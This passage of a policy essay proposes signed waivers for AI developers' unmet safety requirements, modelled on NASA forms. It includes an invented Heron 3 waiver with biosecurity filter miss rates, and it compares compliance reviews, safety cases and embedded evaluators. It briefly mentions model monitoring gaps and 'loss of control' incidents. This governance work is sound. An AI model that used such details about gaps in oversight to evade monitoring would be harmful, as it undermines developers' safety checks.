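Without a form, a decision may be recorded only in somebody's email. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times story, reports that two OpenAI employees wrote to executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

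The public knows about this exchange because reporters saw the messages. It isn't clear that OpenAI's framework required the monitoring, so a waiver might not have been needed. If it had been, an executive would have had to sign for the decision and set a date for fixing the problem.

A waiver would also let a developer admit to taking a risk without abandoning the rule. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, set out three options for a company in Anthropic's position. It could pause as it had pledged, keep the pledge but use the competitor clause, or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. A waiver would be a fourth option, in which the person who signed would accept the risk as the company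 had estimated it, even if it was large.

A waiver procedure only works for a compliance gap that somebody can close. Williams and Freund note Holden Karnofsky's claim that some of the highest security standards are not currently achievable. A developer bound to one of those standards would keep renewing its waiver without getting much closer to compliance, so it would be more honest to revise the requirement.

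### A model waiver

The waiver below is for an invented model, Heron 3. The developer's framework requires filters against biological misuse to work on every type of input, but the image filter is not good enough yet. Forty hospitals want to start using the model to read scans.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Requirement | Section 6.2: "Before release, filters must block at least 95 per cent of test requests for help with biological weapons, for each type of input." Heron 3 passes for text and fails for images. |
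| 2. Who asked | Petra Lindqvist, product lead for Heron 3, on 22 February. |
| 3. Who approved | Samuel Adeyemi, head of safeguards assurance, who reports to the board's safety committee, approved the request. Ruth Castellano, chief executive, accepted the risk. Both signed on 26 February. |
| 4. Reasons and evidence | The image filter blocked 324 of 400 test requests (81 per cent); it needed to block 380. Engineers will deliver a retrained filter on 22 March and test it for a week. The hospitals' trial starts on 1 March and cannot run on text alone. A biosecurity adviser objected that a thief could use a stolen hospital account. In response, every user will need a physical security key. |
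| 5. Scope and expiry | Image input for named staff at 40 hospitals, from 1 March to 5 April. Compensating safeguards: nobody else gets image input; each user can upload 50 images a day; staff read any image conversation that is not about a patient within 24 hours. One confirmed attempt at misuse ends the waiver. Image input switches off on 5 April unless the new filter has passed. |
| 6. Who else sees it | The board's safety committee and an outside reviewer, within three working days. The public gets a summary at release and the test figures once the new filter is working. |
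| 7. Record | Waiver 14, filed beside section 6.2 and kept for ten years. |

The two signatures under item 3 are based on the waiver form for safety requirements in NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010). On that form, the safety official confirms that the project has measured the change in risk, listed ways to reduce it and documented everyone's concerns. The manager who separately accepts the risk must be senior to whoever requested the waiver.

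NASA also asks why the project can't achieve its aims without relief from the requirement. The Heron waiver is weakest on this question, because the hospitals could presumably wait five weeks. But a critic who thinks the trial was not worth the risk can at least see what the company weighed against that risk.

### Could the developer find that it needs no waiver?

The Heron team could avoid the form by persuading the company that the model falls below the biology threshold, because Section 6.2 would then not apply.

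NASA treats a claim that a safety requirement does not apply as a request for relief from that requirement. The person making the claim must first produce a documented, peer-reviewed analysis, and the supporting papers go to headquarters within three weeks of the decision. NASA used to call these findings "exceptions" but now processes them as waivers or deviations. If a project instead claims that its own version of a requirement is just as good, the organisation that imposed the requirement decides whether that version meets the original intent.

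An AI developer could use a similar procedure for close calls. If a model came within, say, a tenth of a threshold, or the company could not rule out that the model had crossed it, a finding that no safeguard was required would need the same signatures as a waiver and the same space for objections. METR's figure for Anthropic's research, just short of a doubling, would easily have qualified for this procedure.

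Waivers might also make developers more candid about whether a model has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare this, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A developer that could get a temporary waiver would have less reason to avoid the declaration. The effect may be small, since a waiver also brings unwelcome attention, and peer reviewers who share the company's assumptions could approve a mistaken finding in good faith.

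### Could it rewrite the requirement instead?

AI developers can change their requirements far more freely than NASA could under configuration control. OpenAI expects to update its Frontier Governance Framework as its processes and the law change.

A notice period would remove most of the advantage of a last-minute revision. The developer could promise that changes weakening a safeguard will take effect 60 days after publication, while changes strengthening one take effect immediately. A model released during those 60 days would have to meet the old rule or have a waiver. The Heron team could not lower the pass mark from 95 to 80 per cent on the Friday before launch. Under the same rule, Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its security standard would not have taken effect in time for the release of Claude Opus 4.

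The developer could try to delete the notice period as well. But if the notice period also applied to its own deletion, removing it without notice would probably breach California's SB 53.

### Would written admissions be too dangerous?

A company's lawyers might object to a waiver procedure. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that evidence that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately may help establish negligence in court. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the attorney general has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. In a case like this, signed waivers could be used as evidence that the company knew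 about a risk and accepted it.

A company that signs no waivers still has emails that could be used as evidence. A waiver that measures the shortfall and lists what the company did about it is better evidence of care than an email telling staff to hurry, provided the company did those things. The company would also need to write the waiver procedure into its framework, because otherwise, in California, each waiver could be evidence of a breach. Some companies might prefer to have a law firm handle the waivers, because confidential legal communications are often protected from disclosure, but that would keep the waivers from the people who are supposed to check them.

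The security objection is harder to dismiss. Anyone who read the Heron waiver would learn that about one dangerous image request in five gets past the filter. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to reach banking data held by Capital One. They suggest restricting reviewers' access by role, logging the files they open and using special rooms for sensitive documents. The same measures would suit a waiver file. The developer could also wait until a weakness is fixed before publishing the details, as in the Heron example.

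Employees may be reluctant to put objections in a permanent file. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the three warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising concerns. Whichever side is right, the dismissals may make other advisers hesitate to object. The Heron waiver therefore records the biosecurity adviser's objection without a name, but it must name the people who requested the waiver and those who approved it.

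### What if waivers become routine?

The shuttle had thousands of waivers by 2003, many of them unreviewed for a decade, and a developer that releases models every few weeks could also accumulate unreviewed waivers. Expiry dates help only if renewal is difficult. In the Heron case, Adeyemi might be allowed to extend the waiver once, on the basis of new test results, and only the board could extend it again. If later models kept needing waivers from section 6.2, the company would have to hold them back or admit that it no longer intended to reach 95 per cent.

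If someone files a dissenting opinion against a decision that NASA had delegated to a lower level, the officials there can no longer decide the request, and it goes to the agency's safety chief.

Developers would need a faster route for emergencies. NASA allows one during live operations, and verbal agreement is enough if the right official is away and time is critical. Such a waiver covers only the immediate operation for a specific period. Staff must submit the form within three business days, and the usual officials then review the decision. One permitted ground is avoiding "real-time operational constraints". An AI developer should not copy that wording, because a product team would soon argue that a release date was such a constraint.

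David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, thinks the problem is the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He is probably right that a waiver form will not slow down a company determined to hurry. But it would let the board count, for example, how many waivers expired before anyone had fixed the problems they covered.

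### Who could refuse?

Adeyemi does not work for the product team, but the same company pays him, and he may own shares that would gain value if Heron 3 sold well. NASA's Technical Authorities also work for the organisation they check, but they have separate funding and NASA has no shares. A developer could make the approver more independent by letting the board set the approver's pay and budget and requiring the board's consent for dismissal. Williams and Freund suggest a related step, that Anthropic could require its board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability.

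An outside body would be better placed to refuse a waiver. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. There is no sign yet that it would rule on individual releases, and if it did, it would have to be willing to turn down its own founders. A government regulator would be more independent, but it would need staff who could judge within days whether an 81 per cent filter is tolerable for five weeks.

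The objection with the least satisfactory answer is that a company using an internal waiver would still be giving itself permission to take the risk, although the waiver would make it clearer who in the company had made that decision.

### How existing proposals compare

Three other proposals would do part of a waiver's job, and developers have begun to adopt all of them.

| | Before or after the decision? | Where a missing safeguard would appear | Who checks |
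|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Before | On its own form | An approver outside the product team |
| Compliance review | Usually after | As noncompliance, unless an exception clause covers it | An outside reviewer |
| Safety case | Before | As a weakness in the argument for going ahead | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| Embedded evaluators | Either | In the evaluators' report, if they notice it and it is within their scope | The evaluators |

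In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a company has followed its framework, without judging whether the framework is good enough. Homewood and colleagues sketch versions that differ in strength. In the lightest, one of the big four accounting firms looks at documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company does not delay any work if the result is bad. In the most thorough, the review is annual and also uses technical experts, staff interviews and system logs, and the company holds back some of its work until it complies in key areas.

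The reviewer may need to turn each promise into something testable. That would be easy for Section 6.2 of the Heron framework, but if a promise is too vague, the reviewer may have to report that compliance can't be determined. Reviewers also have a reason to be lenient, because they want the client to hire them again. A file of waivers would simplify their work, since a missing safeguard without a waiver would be a breach. Published reviews could also help a developer decide whether a competitor has comparable safeguards.

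Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to compliance reviews by May 2025. Anthropic's review is mainly about procedure, so it might not detect a weak filter. Illinois will require broader outside audits from 2028.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

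*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes an OpenAI procedure with several features that a waiver would need. A colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the case, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. The board's safety committee can read the document, and auditors get enough access to verify it. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs.

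This is stricter than the 2025 framework, which lets the chief executive overrule the safety advisers. However, a safety case supports the conclusion that the run is safe enough, so the people writing it have a reason to argue that the other protections make up for a missing safeguard, whereas a waiver starts with the company admitting that it has not met the requirement. In addition, everyone with a veto is an OpenAI executive, and one of them runs research.

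OpenAI was putting the guidelines into practice in September, and by 18 November it reported that it had introduced safety cases. Mowshowitz thought full implementation would put the company far ahead of where it had been, though he was not sure it would be enough.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR employees can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval, subject to limited redactions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports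 that METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect because METR is a private organisation that Anthropic invited in. METR does not take money from AI companies, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* notes that critics of private auditors fear conflicts of interest like those in accounting and want governments to regulate instead. Most of Anthropic's outside evaluators will have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need permission to publish their results.

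METR's team is well placed to notice a missing safeguard because its remit includes safety practices, but it would first have to find out about the decision to go without one. If Anthropic kept a file of waivers, six people with access to it could check each waiver against what the company had done. The reported terms do not let them block a release.

OpenAI's four outside assessors have narrower assignments. None covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz regards as an evaluator's main job. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. One of the four, Transluce, will see documentation from the safety cases during its six-week assessment but cannot publish results about models that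 OpenAI uses only internally.
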